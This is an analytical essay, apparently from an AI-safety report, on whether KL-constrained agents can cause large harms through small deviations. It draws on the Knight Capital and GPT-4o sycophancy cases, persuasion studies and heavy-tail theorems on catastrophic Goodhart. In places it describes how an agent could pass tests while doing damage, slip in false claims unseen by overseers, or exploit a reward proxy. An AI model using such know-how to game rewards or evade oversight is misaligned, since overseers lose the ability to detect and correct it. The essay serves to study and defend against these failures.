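Research on random edits gives a better idea of how often small details in software matter than accident reports do, because nobody investigates a typo that had no effect. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Schulte and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs, 14 of them production software, such as deleting, copying or swapping pieces of code. More than 30% of the changes were neutral, meaning the altered program still passed all its tests, and this share depended only slightly on how good the tests were.

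Software is therefore less brittle than premise 1 might suggest. Many of the random edits that matter also fail a test, so programmers can catch them before customers are affected. The dangerous edits are those that matter but pass the tests, such as CrowdStrike's miscount, which would have counted as neutral for five months. Results for random edits also don't carry over to chosen ones. If one possible edit in a million is disastrous, someone who edits at random will almost never make it, but an agent that can recognise the disastrous edit needs to make only that one.

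### Finance

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The fault was in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the fault arose.

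1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused an old on/off setting, which had once activated Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth.
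5. On 1 August, orders with the setting switched on reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders were complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake.

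The technician's omission was small and easy to make, but the router behaved very differently from usual that morning. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have detected the fault, but the SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this kind. The case supports premise 1 because a great deal depended on one missed server. It doesn't support premise 3, that an agent can cause a drastic outcome while behaving almost as usual, because the router's behaviour changed drastically.

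The omission cost $460 million partly because Knight missed several chances to limit the damage. From about 8 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw an unusual position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the router did not stop automatically when the position exceeded that limit. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

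The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. At that rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions. Even so, much of the loss resulted from what Knight did, or failed to do, after the technician missed a server. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

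On 23 April 2013, intruders took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false message of about a dozen words, saying that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. The news agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

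The message was short, but an accurate news agency would almost never send it, so the intruders' policy was very far from the reference. The lasting loss was also much smaller than $136 billion, because people who bought at the bottom gained roughly as much as the sellers lost. Still, the episode shows that one trusted account could move a market before most traders had checked the news.

Exchanges limit sudden moves with *circuit breakers*, rules that automatically halt trading when prices change too much. In the United States, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, though neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Other rules pause trading in a single stock if its price moves too far from its recent average. A halt gives traders time to check the news, cancel orders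 and disconnect faulty systems, but it does not reverse trades already made.

The fall caused by the false tweet was much too small to trigger a market-wide halt. A market-wide circuit breaker would also have been poor at detecting Knight's error, because Knight was buying some stocks while selling nearly as much of others, so the effects on an index would partly cancel. The SEC's rule works closer to the source by requiring brokers to block orders that exceed a preset capital limit. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's router even if the wider market looked normal.

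### Persuasion

In persuasion, the concern is that an AI system might find the few words that would change a listener's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well current systems persuade people but did not test whether a few well-chosen words were responsible.

In their first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.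 The debaters had voted on which issues the experiments would use, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could earn cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
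| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

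These large effects don't seem to come from small details. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure is a correlation, and the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiments can't show that claims alone were responsible. They suggest that the AI succeeded mainly by providing more information, faster. An overseer could easily tell these AI conversations from the human ones by counting words.

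Within each group of human persuaders, individuals differed very little in average effect, with a typical standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Persuaders who said they relied on stories, personal values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. This also suggests that outcomes did not depend heavily on subtle choices of wording, since one would then expect some people to be much better at making those choices. A particular phrase might still matter greatly to one listener, because these averages would not show effects that differed from person to person.

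False claims are a more worrying kind of small edit. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. False claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones. A system could therefore replace a true figure with a false one without becoming much less persuasive. Most listeners wouldn't notice, and an overseer who judged the conversation by asking the listener afterwards probably wouldn't either.

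Most of the effect on opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a temporary change of mind can have permanent results if the person acts on it at once. In a fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. The charity kept that money, even though neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

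Each conversation in these experiments had low stakes, but the stakes become high when one system talks to a very large number of people, as ChatGPT does. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

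The update was routine. OpenAI had made several other changes to the model's personality and helpfulness over the previous year. This one combined several modifications that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The results of the company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

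OpenAI's staff recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If a change of tone led one in 100,000 of them to make a serious mistake, that would be 5,000 people.

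OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it made no special announcement. It did not publish the statistical distance between the two versions, so whether the update was small by that measure is unknown. The update would have made most answers only slightly worse, so each answer generally had low leverage. The decision to release it had much higher leverage, because it changed all the answers at once and their faults were all in the same direction. OpenAI's staff, not the model, made that decision.

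### Can an agent foresee which small acts matter?

Nobody at CrowdStrike or Knight was looking for a small act with a large effect, and there is no sign that the coding agents were either. These accidents show that high-leverage acts exist, but not how well an agent could find them deliberately. The false tweet was deliberate, but humans posted it, and they may not have been trying to move the stock market.

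The GPT-4o update comes closer to premise 2. Training reinforced answers that earned high rewards, and users sometimes rated agreeable answers higher. Sycophancy could therefore increase without anyone, including the model, foreseeing the consequences. Trial and error can find a small change that raises the proxy if results come back quickly enough and the process can repeat many times.

Software often meets both conditions. An agent can read a program, run a copy, edit it and observe the result thousands of times, so it doesn't need a theory that predicts which edit will matter. CrowdStrike's faulty file would probably have crashed a test computer as readily as a customer's, so finding the fault would not have taken much foresight. Developers can use the same method to find faults before release, and CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern before sending it out. An agent has an advantage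 over its overseers only if it searches further than they do or knows about conditions that their test copy leaves out.

Elsewhere, an agent may have to forecast the effects of an act that it can try only once. In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially until they dominate the outcome. Suppose an observer measures the starting conditions with an error δ, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. If λ is the rate at which errors grow, the forecast remains useful for a time T of about:

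T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

In this formula, the length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Suppose that every bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its position by five, and that a forecast is useless once the error reaches 2 centimetres. With time counted in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6. An observer who measures the ball's starting position to within 0.1 millimetres can forecast ln(200)/1.6, or about three bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely, to within about the width of an atom, extends the forecast to about twelve bounces.

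Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI development, used pinball to make this argument in 2023. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, he concluded that chaos limits some predictions, however intelligent the predictor. If human brains are chaotic in the relevant ways, which he thinks is plausible, even a very advanced AI system could not predict in detail what a particular person will do far in the future.

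Extreme sensitivity is different from leverage. A butterfly that flaps its wings may change where a storm occurs several weeks later. But an agent can't exploit this sensitivity, because nobody can measure the atmosphere well enough to know whether a particular flap will cause a storm or prevent one. Given everything that anyone could measure, the expected damage is almost the same whether or not the butterfly flaps, so the flap has close to zero leverage.

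AI Impacts also published Heninger's argument on the forum LessWrong, where critics replied that control doesn't require long-range prediction. A skilled pinball player can catch the ball on a raised flipper and hold it still, which removes most of the accumulated error. The player then needs to predict only the next shot.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that the same idea works for chaotic systems more generally. A chaotic system keeps passing near states or cycles that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. Their method waits until the system comes near one, then makes a small adjustment to bring it closer, and repeats the adjustment whenever the system starts to drift away.

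A simple equation shows how quickly a small error can grow. The sequence starts with a number x between 0 and 1, and each step replaces x with r × x × (1 − x). With r = 3.9, the sequence is chaotic. There is a value near 0.7436 at which x would stay the same forever, but any small error grows by a factor of about 1.9 at each step. An error of 0.001 becomes about 90 times larger after seven steps.

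Suppose a controller measures x as 0.001 too high and raises r from 3.90 to 3.91 for a single step. The next value is 3.91 × 0.7446 × 0.2554, which is almost exactly 0.7436. This change of about 0.25% in r cancels the error. The controller had to measure x accurately, know how r affects the next value, and act before the error grew, but it needed to forecast only one step ahead.

NASA used a related form of sensitivity to steer ISEE-3, a spacecraft launched in 1978 to study the solar wind. It spent several years near a balance point between the Earth and the Sun, where small changes in its speed could lead to very different paths later. From 1982, flight controllers used modest amounts of fuel and a series of close passes by the Moon to send it towards the comet Giacobini–Zinner, which it reached in September 1985. They could calculate these manoeuvres because the gravity of a few large bodies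 is well understood and nothing in the solar system was reacting to their plan. They could also correct the spacecraft's path along the way.

An agent that tries to influence a market or an election can't measure the whole system or run an exact copy of it, and other people respond to what it does. It can still use feedback, for example by trying several messages and repeating whichever works best. Heninger's ceiling on prediction therefore does not rule out manipulation. It applies most strongly to an agent that must choose one decisive act long in advance, with no chance to correct it. An agent that uses feedback can manage with much shorter forecasts, but it needs repeated access to the system, and each correction gives its overseers another chance to observe it and intervene.

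## Very large losses at very small probabilities

An agent that stays close to the reference policy can raise the probability of a disaster only slightly. The basic guarantee multiplies this change in probability by the range of possible losses to get a limit on expected loss. If losses have no upper limit, the product is infinite, so the guarantee doesn't limit expected loss at all. A better proof can sometimes give a finite limit, depending on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases.

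### Light and heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution gives the probability that a quantity exceeds t, for large values of t. Suppose a loss exceeds t with probability e^(−t). It then exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 times, and 20 about once in 485 million. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the loss exceeds 10 once in 100 times and 20 once in 400.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(at) times this probability grows without limit for every positive a. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Heavy-tailed distributions include the lognormal and *power laws*, in which the probability of exceeding t falls roughly as t^(−α), where α is the *tail index*. A lower index means a heavier tail.

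### Raising the mean without limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on KL divergence does not limit the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity. For any heavy-tailed reference distribution, any target M and any KL limit above zero, there is a distribution within the limit whose mean is greater than M (Theorem 1).

Take the distribution with tail 1/t², starting at 1, which has a mean of 2. It exceeds one million with probability 10^(−12). Now raise that probability to 10^(−4) by making every value above one million likelier by the same factor, and scale down the probabilities of all lower values to make room. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is:

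10^(−4) × ln(10^(−4)/10^(−12)) + (1 − 10^(−4)) × ln((1 − 10^(−4))/(1 − 10^(−12))) ≈ 0.0017 nats

Adding a probability of one in 10,000 to values above one million raises the mean by at least 100. The actual rise is about 200, because values above one million average two million in this distribution.

The same rise in the mean takes fewer nats when it comes from larger losses. Raising the probability of a loss above one billion from 10^(−18) to 10^(−7) also adds at least 100 to the mean, but takes only 0.0000024 nats. Raising the probability of a loss above one trillion from 10^(−24) to 10^(−6) adds at least a million and takes 0.00004 nats.

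In general, raising the probability of exceeding t to c/t adds about c or more to the mean. The KL divergence this requires is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. The divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases if ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, which is the condition for a heavy tail. With the exponential tail e^(−t), ln(1/p) equals t, so increasing t does not reduce the divergence. Raising the probability of exceeding one million to 10^(−4) would then require almost 100 nats, instead of 0.0017.

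Theorem 2 shows that if the reference distribution has a light tail, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, and the largest possible rise in the mean shrinks to zero as the limit does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that this rise is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence when the tail falls at least as fast as a normal distribution's. For a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0017 nats allows the mean to rise by at most 0.06.

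### From proxy reward to real loss

Kwa and colleagues treat proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. They extend Theorem 1 to language models, whose reward usually depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore make whole answers more likely based on their reward, as the construction requires. If the error is heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a tiny KL divergence from the original model, with utility no better than that model's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although in their theorems the optimisation fails to improve utility rather than causing a disaster.

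The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, and utility may grow with them. They consider zero utility gain likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, because making each exploit more extreme raises the reward without increasing the divergence.

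Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then utility rises without limit as the penalty weakens. But independence is a strong assumption. Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the proxy's errors depended on the quality of the answers.

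The mathematics of Theorem 1 also holds when the heavy-tailed quantity is real loss. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) had already examined this case for financial risk models. It found that if a model's losses have a tail heavier than exponential, any KL limit around the model, however small, allows alternatives with infinite expected loss. If losses are in units of $1,000, the reference policy in the earlier example has an expected loss of $2,000, and an agent 0.0017 nats away could have an expected loss at least $100,000 higher.

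Monitoring the losses would give little warning of a disaster. An observer's odds that the agent had departed from the reference would rise by a factor of 100 million after a loss above $1 billion, but they would fall slightly after any smaller loss, because the agent makes smaller losses marginally less likely.

Replacing reward with loss changes the agent's motive. Training pushes the agent towards extreme values of the proxy reward, but not towards extreme losses unless they help it earn that reward. The losses that a KL limit permits still matter to designers who want a guarantee.

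The agent must also have control over the losses, because the theorem applies to the expected loss given what the agent does. Earthquake losses may be heavy-tailed, for example, but a bookkeeping agent can't change when an earthquake strikes. The argument therefore requires decisions with enormous leverage, in which the reference policy takes the disastrous option with extremely small but nonzero probability.

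### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences generated by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

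Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best one scored about 2.6 points above Llama's usual output, but the natural logarithm of its probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise matched Llama, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points of average reward. A policy with the same divergence that sampled only from the best-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's own answers would gain far more. The search therefore found no extreme rewards that a policy could reach with a small KL divergence, though it could cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

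Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the sign, which preserves the ranking of answers but stretches the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on these scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model that was not used in training.

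The judge's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with penalties based on *Rényi divergence*, a family of distances with an adjustable order. Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as the order approaches 1, is equivalent to chi-squared divergence at order 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as the order increases. The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties because all the runs used the same coefficient. Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so it restrained the models more strongly.

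In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it token codes directly. Such attacks can earn abnormally high rewards with nonsensical text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate judge's scores rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. The setting was artificial because the reward model never saw the prompts, but the result suggests that a proxy with light tails on ordinary text can have heavier tails on the text that training leads a model to produce.

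Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts and found a range from light to heavy. But their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and by "heavy" they mean that many answers score near the maximum. Theorem 1 can't apply to a bounded reward, so these estimates are not evidence of catastrophic Goodhart.

### Distances that give more protection

A KL limit fails under heavy tails because it lets a very rare action become much more likely. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculated how much more likely an action can become if the reference policy takes it with a very small probability δ. An agent can raise that probability to the order of 1/ln(1/δ) under a fixed KL limit, but only to the order of √δ under a fixed chi-squared limit.

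This result uses the KL divergence of the agent from the reference, the direction that language-model penalties commonly use. The opposite direction would protect even less, because a limit of 0.01 nats on the divergence of the reference from the agent would let the agent take any action with a probability of up to about 1%, even one that the reference never takes.

The table gives the highest probability that an action can reach under three limits.

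| Probability under the reference | KL divergence at most 0.01 nats | Chi-squared divergence at most 0.01 | Ratio cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 640 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |

The ratio cap is the loosest of these limits for the 1-in-1,000 action but the strictest for the other two. For an action with a probability of one in a trillion, the KL limit allows a 500-million-fold increase.

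These differences determine how light the tail must be for each limit to bound expected loss. A ratio cap needs only a finite mean. As in the quantilizer bound, a cap of 10 allows at most ten times the reference's expected loss, provided no loss is negative. A chi-squared limit needs a finite variance, because:

change in expected loss ≤ √(chi-squared divergence × variance of the loss under the reference)

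To see why, let r be the ratio of an action's probability under the agent to its probability under the reference. The change in expected loss is the average, under the reference, of (r − 1) × (loss − mean loss). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the average of (r − 1)², which is the chi-squared divergence, and the average of (loss − mean loss)², which is the variance of the loss. Hsu and colleagues use a similar bound for the error of a reward model after optimisation.

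For power laws, the variance condition also follows from the √δ rule. If the reference exceeds t with probability t^(−α), an agent within a chi-squared limit can raise this probability to the order of t^(−α/2), which halves the tail index. A power law has a finite mean only if its index is above 1, so the worst-case mean is finite only if the original index is above 2, which is also the condition for finite variance. Under a KL limit, the worst-case tail falls only as 1/ln t, so the worst-case mean is infinite for every power law. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) derive worst-case tails for a whole family of distances in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*.

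Some common methods satisfy a ratio cap without anyone calculating the ratio. Best-of-n sampling chooses only from its n draws, so it makes no answer more than n times as likely. Zhang and colleagues accordingly find that it avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart, at least for heavy tails lighter than power laws. But Gao and colleagues tried values of n up to 60,000, and a cap that high would still allow a great deal of harm.

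Developers also fine-tune models on the models' own successful answers. Exact fine-tuning multiplies each answer's probability by its success rate and divides it by the average success rate. If half of all answers succeed, no answer can become more than twice as likely. Russo proves that this procedure finds the best policy, to a first approximation, within a chi-squared limit whose size depends on the data. Real fine-tuning only approximates this calculation, and repeated rounds can compound the changes in probability.

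### How heavy the tails of real losses are

For a tail index of 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times rarer. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the expected loss is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of the tail index for many kinds of loss.

| Kind of loss | Estimated tail index |
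|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 |
| Some wind catastrophes | About 0.7 |
| Operational losses in eight lines of banking business | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |

Operational losses come from failures of procedures, people or systems, as in Knight Capital's case. Six of the eight banking estimates were below 1, two significantly. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) likewise found that losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020 mostly fitted distributions with an infinite mean, regardless of business sector. If the reference policy's losses really followed such a distribution, even a ratio cap would give no useful bound, because ten times an infinite expected loss is still infinite.

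Returns on financial assets usually have lighter tails. According to Chen and Wang, they typically have a finite mean, but the average of their fourth or fifth power is infinite. A KL limit would give no bound for such returns, but a chi-squared limit would give one wherever their variance is finite.

These estimates are uncertain because they depend on a few large losses. The Hill estimator, a common method, uses only the largest observations, and its result can change with the number included. The figures also describe losses per recorded incident rather than per decision. If only one decision in a million causes an incident, the probability of any given large loss is a million times lower per decision than per incident, but the tail index is the same. More importantly, the figures do not separate losses that depend on an agent's choices from those that depend on luck. They show that very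 heavy tails are plausible in areas where software agents work, but not that any particular agent could exploit them.

### If every loss is finite

No real loss is infinite. Chen and Wang raise this objection themselves, noting that the world contains a limited amount of money. Kwa and colleagues similarly point out that a reward model that accepts only a limited length of text has finitely many possible inputs, so its reward has a maximum. If the loss has a maximum, each of these distances gives a bound, but the bound may be too large to be useful.

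Suppose losses follow a power law starting at $1,000, and any loss above $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, counts as $100 trillion. The table shows the greatest increase in expected loss that each limit allows, for a tail index of 2 and for an index of 0.65, which is typical of the cyber estimates.

| | Tail index 2 | Tail index 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's expected loss | $2,000 | $20 million |
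| Increase with total variation at most 0.01 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Increase with KL divergence at most 0.01 nats | $24 billion | $116 billion |
| Increase with chi-squared divergence at most 0.01 | $690 | $3.2 billion |
| Increase with a ratio cap of 10 | $4,300 | $182 million |

With an index of 2, the KL limit allows an increase of $24 billion over an expected loss of $2,000, which is too large for the limit to be much of a safeguard. The chi-squared limit allows an increase of only $690, although the variance would be infinite without the $100 trillion maximum loss. The maximum therefore makes the chi-squared limit useful in this case, but not the KL limit.

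With an index of 0.65, none of the limits is very reassuring. Even the reference's expected loss depends heavily on the assumed maximum loss, falling from $20 million to $9 million if that maximum is lowered to $10 trillion. Kruse and colleagues call the choice of cut-off "somewhat arbitrary", and Chen and Wang warn that imposing one can give varying or even misleading results. The designers would also have to know the tail index, and they could learn little from 10,000 uneventful decisions about losses that occur once in a trillion.

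Designers can easily cap a proxy by clipping it, which prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge losses. Clipping the reward also leaves the real losses unchanged, so a cap on the losses themselves would help more. If nothing the agent did could cost more than $1 billion, the increase that the KL limit allows, with an index of 2, would fall from $24 billion to about $530,000.

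## Small differences that add up over long tasks

Even with a cap on the largest possible loss, designers still have to decide how to count distance. In the earlier example of a program with 100 comparisons, small differences at each comparison added up to a large overall difference. A longer task can produce the same overall difference from much smaller individual ones.

Suppose a task has 10,000 steps, and one slip at any step ruins the result. The reference policy slips with probability 0.00001 per step and the agent with probability 0.0001, independently across steps. The KL divergence at each step is 0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.00001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.99999), or about 0.00014 nats. That is less than a hundredth of the 0.02 nats described earlier as a very strict budget. Yet the chance of at least one slip during the task rises from 9.5% to 63%, as it did with the 100 comparisons.

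### The chain rule

The 0.00014 nats are misleading because they describe one step, while the 63% describes the whole task. The *chain rule* connects the two. The probability of a trajectory is a product of many factors: the probability of the first situation, then of each action, then of each situation that follows. The environment supplies the probabilities of the situations, and these are the same for both policies, so they cancel when one divides the agent's probability by the reference's. Only the actions remain. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so averaging over the agent's trajectories gives:

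KL divergence over the task = expected sum of the KL divergences at each step

The steps counted here are the ones in situations the agent reaches. In the example, 10,000 steps of 0.00014 nats add up to 1.4 nats, which isn't small. An observer who knew both policies would need only about five tasks, on average, to raise the odds that they were watching the agent rather than the other policy by a factor of 1,000.

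The per-step divergence also depends on what designers count as a step. If they divided the same work into a million steps, each would have a hundredth of the slip probability and about a hundredth of the divergence, but the total would still be 1.4 nats.

| Measure | One step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.00009 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence | 0.00014 nats | 1.4 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.00081 | About 3,300 |
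| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 10^10,000 |

Chi-squared divergence and probability ratios grow much faster than KL divergence because they multiply from step to step instead of adding. The largest ratio belongs to a trajectory with a slip at every step, which will never happen in practice. But the growth matters for quantilizers. After ten steps, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately at each step can make some trajectories ten billion times as likely as they are under the reference. To keep the guarantee of at most ten times the reference's expected cost, it would have to choose among plans for the whole task.

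The reference in this example ruins almost one task in ten, but a small per-step divergence can allow a large increase in risk even when the reference is much safer. If the reference slipped only once in a billion steps, an agent with the same divergence of 0.00014 nats per step could slip once in about 62,000. Over 10,000 steps, that would raise the chance of a ruined task from one in 100,000 to about 15%.

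### Why a penalty on per-step distance gives no guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* (Theorem A.5) that no penalty on per-step distance, however heavy, prevents this in every environment. The result covers any penalty that increases with an f-divergence between the agent's and the reference's actions, averaged over steps. For each such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores better than the reference on proxy reward minus the penalty, but worse on the true reward.

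The proof uses an environment with four situations, A, B, C and D. The agent can't leave A, B or D, but in C it can stay or move to D. Later steps count for slightly less than earlier ones, which has the same effect as a small fixed chance that the task ends after each step. In the case shown in the table, that chance is 0.001. The reference moves from C to D with probability 0.001 per step, and the agent does so with probability 0.002.

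| Situation | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference's share of time | Agent's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| B | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| C | +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| D | −1 | +1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Under the reference policy, proxy and true reward agree three quarters of the time, so their correlation is 0.5 and the proxy looks reasonable. By leaving C sooner, the agent raises its average proxy reward from 0 to 0.083 and lowers its average true reward from 0 to −0.083. Its average KL divergence from the reference is only 0.00003 nats per step, so a penalty proportional to the divergence would need a coefficient of about 2,600 to cancel the gain in proxy reward.

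If the task is ten times longer and both probabilities of leaving C are ten times smaller, the shares of time barely change. But the per-step divergence falls to a tenth, so the coefficient would have to be ten times larger to compensate. Any coefficient the designers choose will therefore be too small for a long enough task.

The loss in this construction is never more than about a sixth of the true reward's standard deviation. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against doing worse than the reference, but it doesn't show that the result will be disastrous. Laidlaw and colleagues fix the penalty first and then pick an environment where it fails, but designers who knew how long an action's effects would last could choose a penalty large enough to keep the loss small.

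### A guarantee from occupancy measures

The shares of time in the table are occupancy measures, and they differ noticeably between the two policies even though the actions hardly do. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee based on this difference (Theorem 5.1). Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Measure each policy's gain over the reference in standard deviations of the reward concerned, again under the reference. Then:

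true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures)]

The proof takes three steps.

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. Subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. What remains is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Its mean under the reference is 0 and its variance is 1 − r².
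2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the discussion of heavy tails. Moving from the reference to the agent can raise the average of this remainder by at most the square root of its variance times the chi-squared divergence.
3. Under the agent, that average equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives the result.

In the four-situation example, the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures is about 0.028, so the square root is about 0.144. The proxy gain is 0.083, so the bracket is negative, and designers who maximised it would prefer the reference to the agent. Lengthening the task wouldn't change this, because the share of time spent in each situation stays the same.

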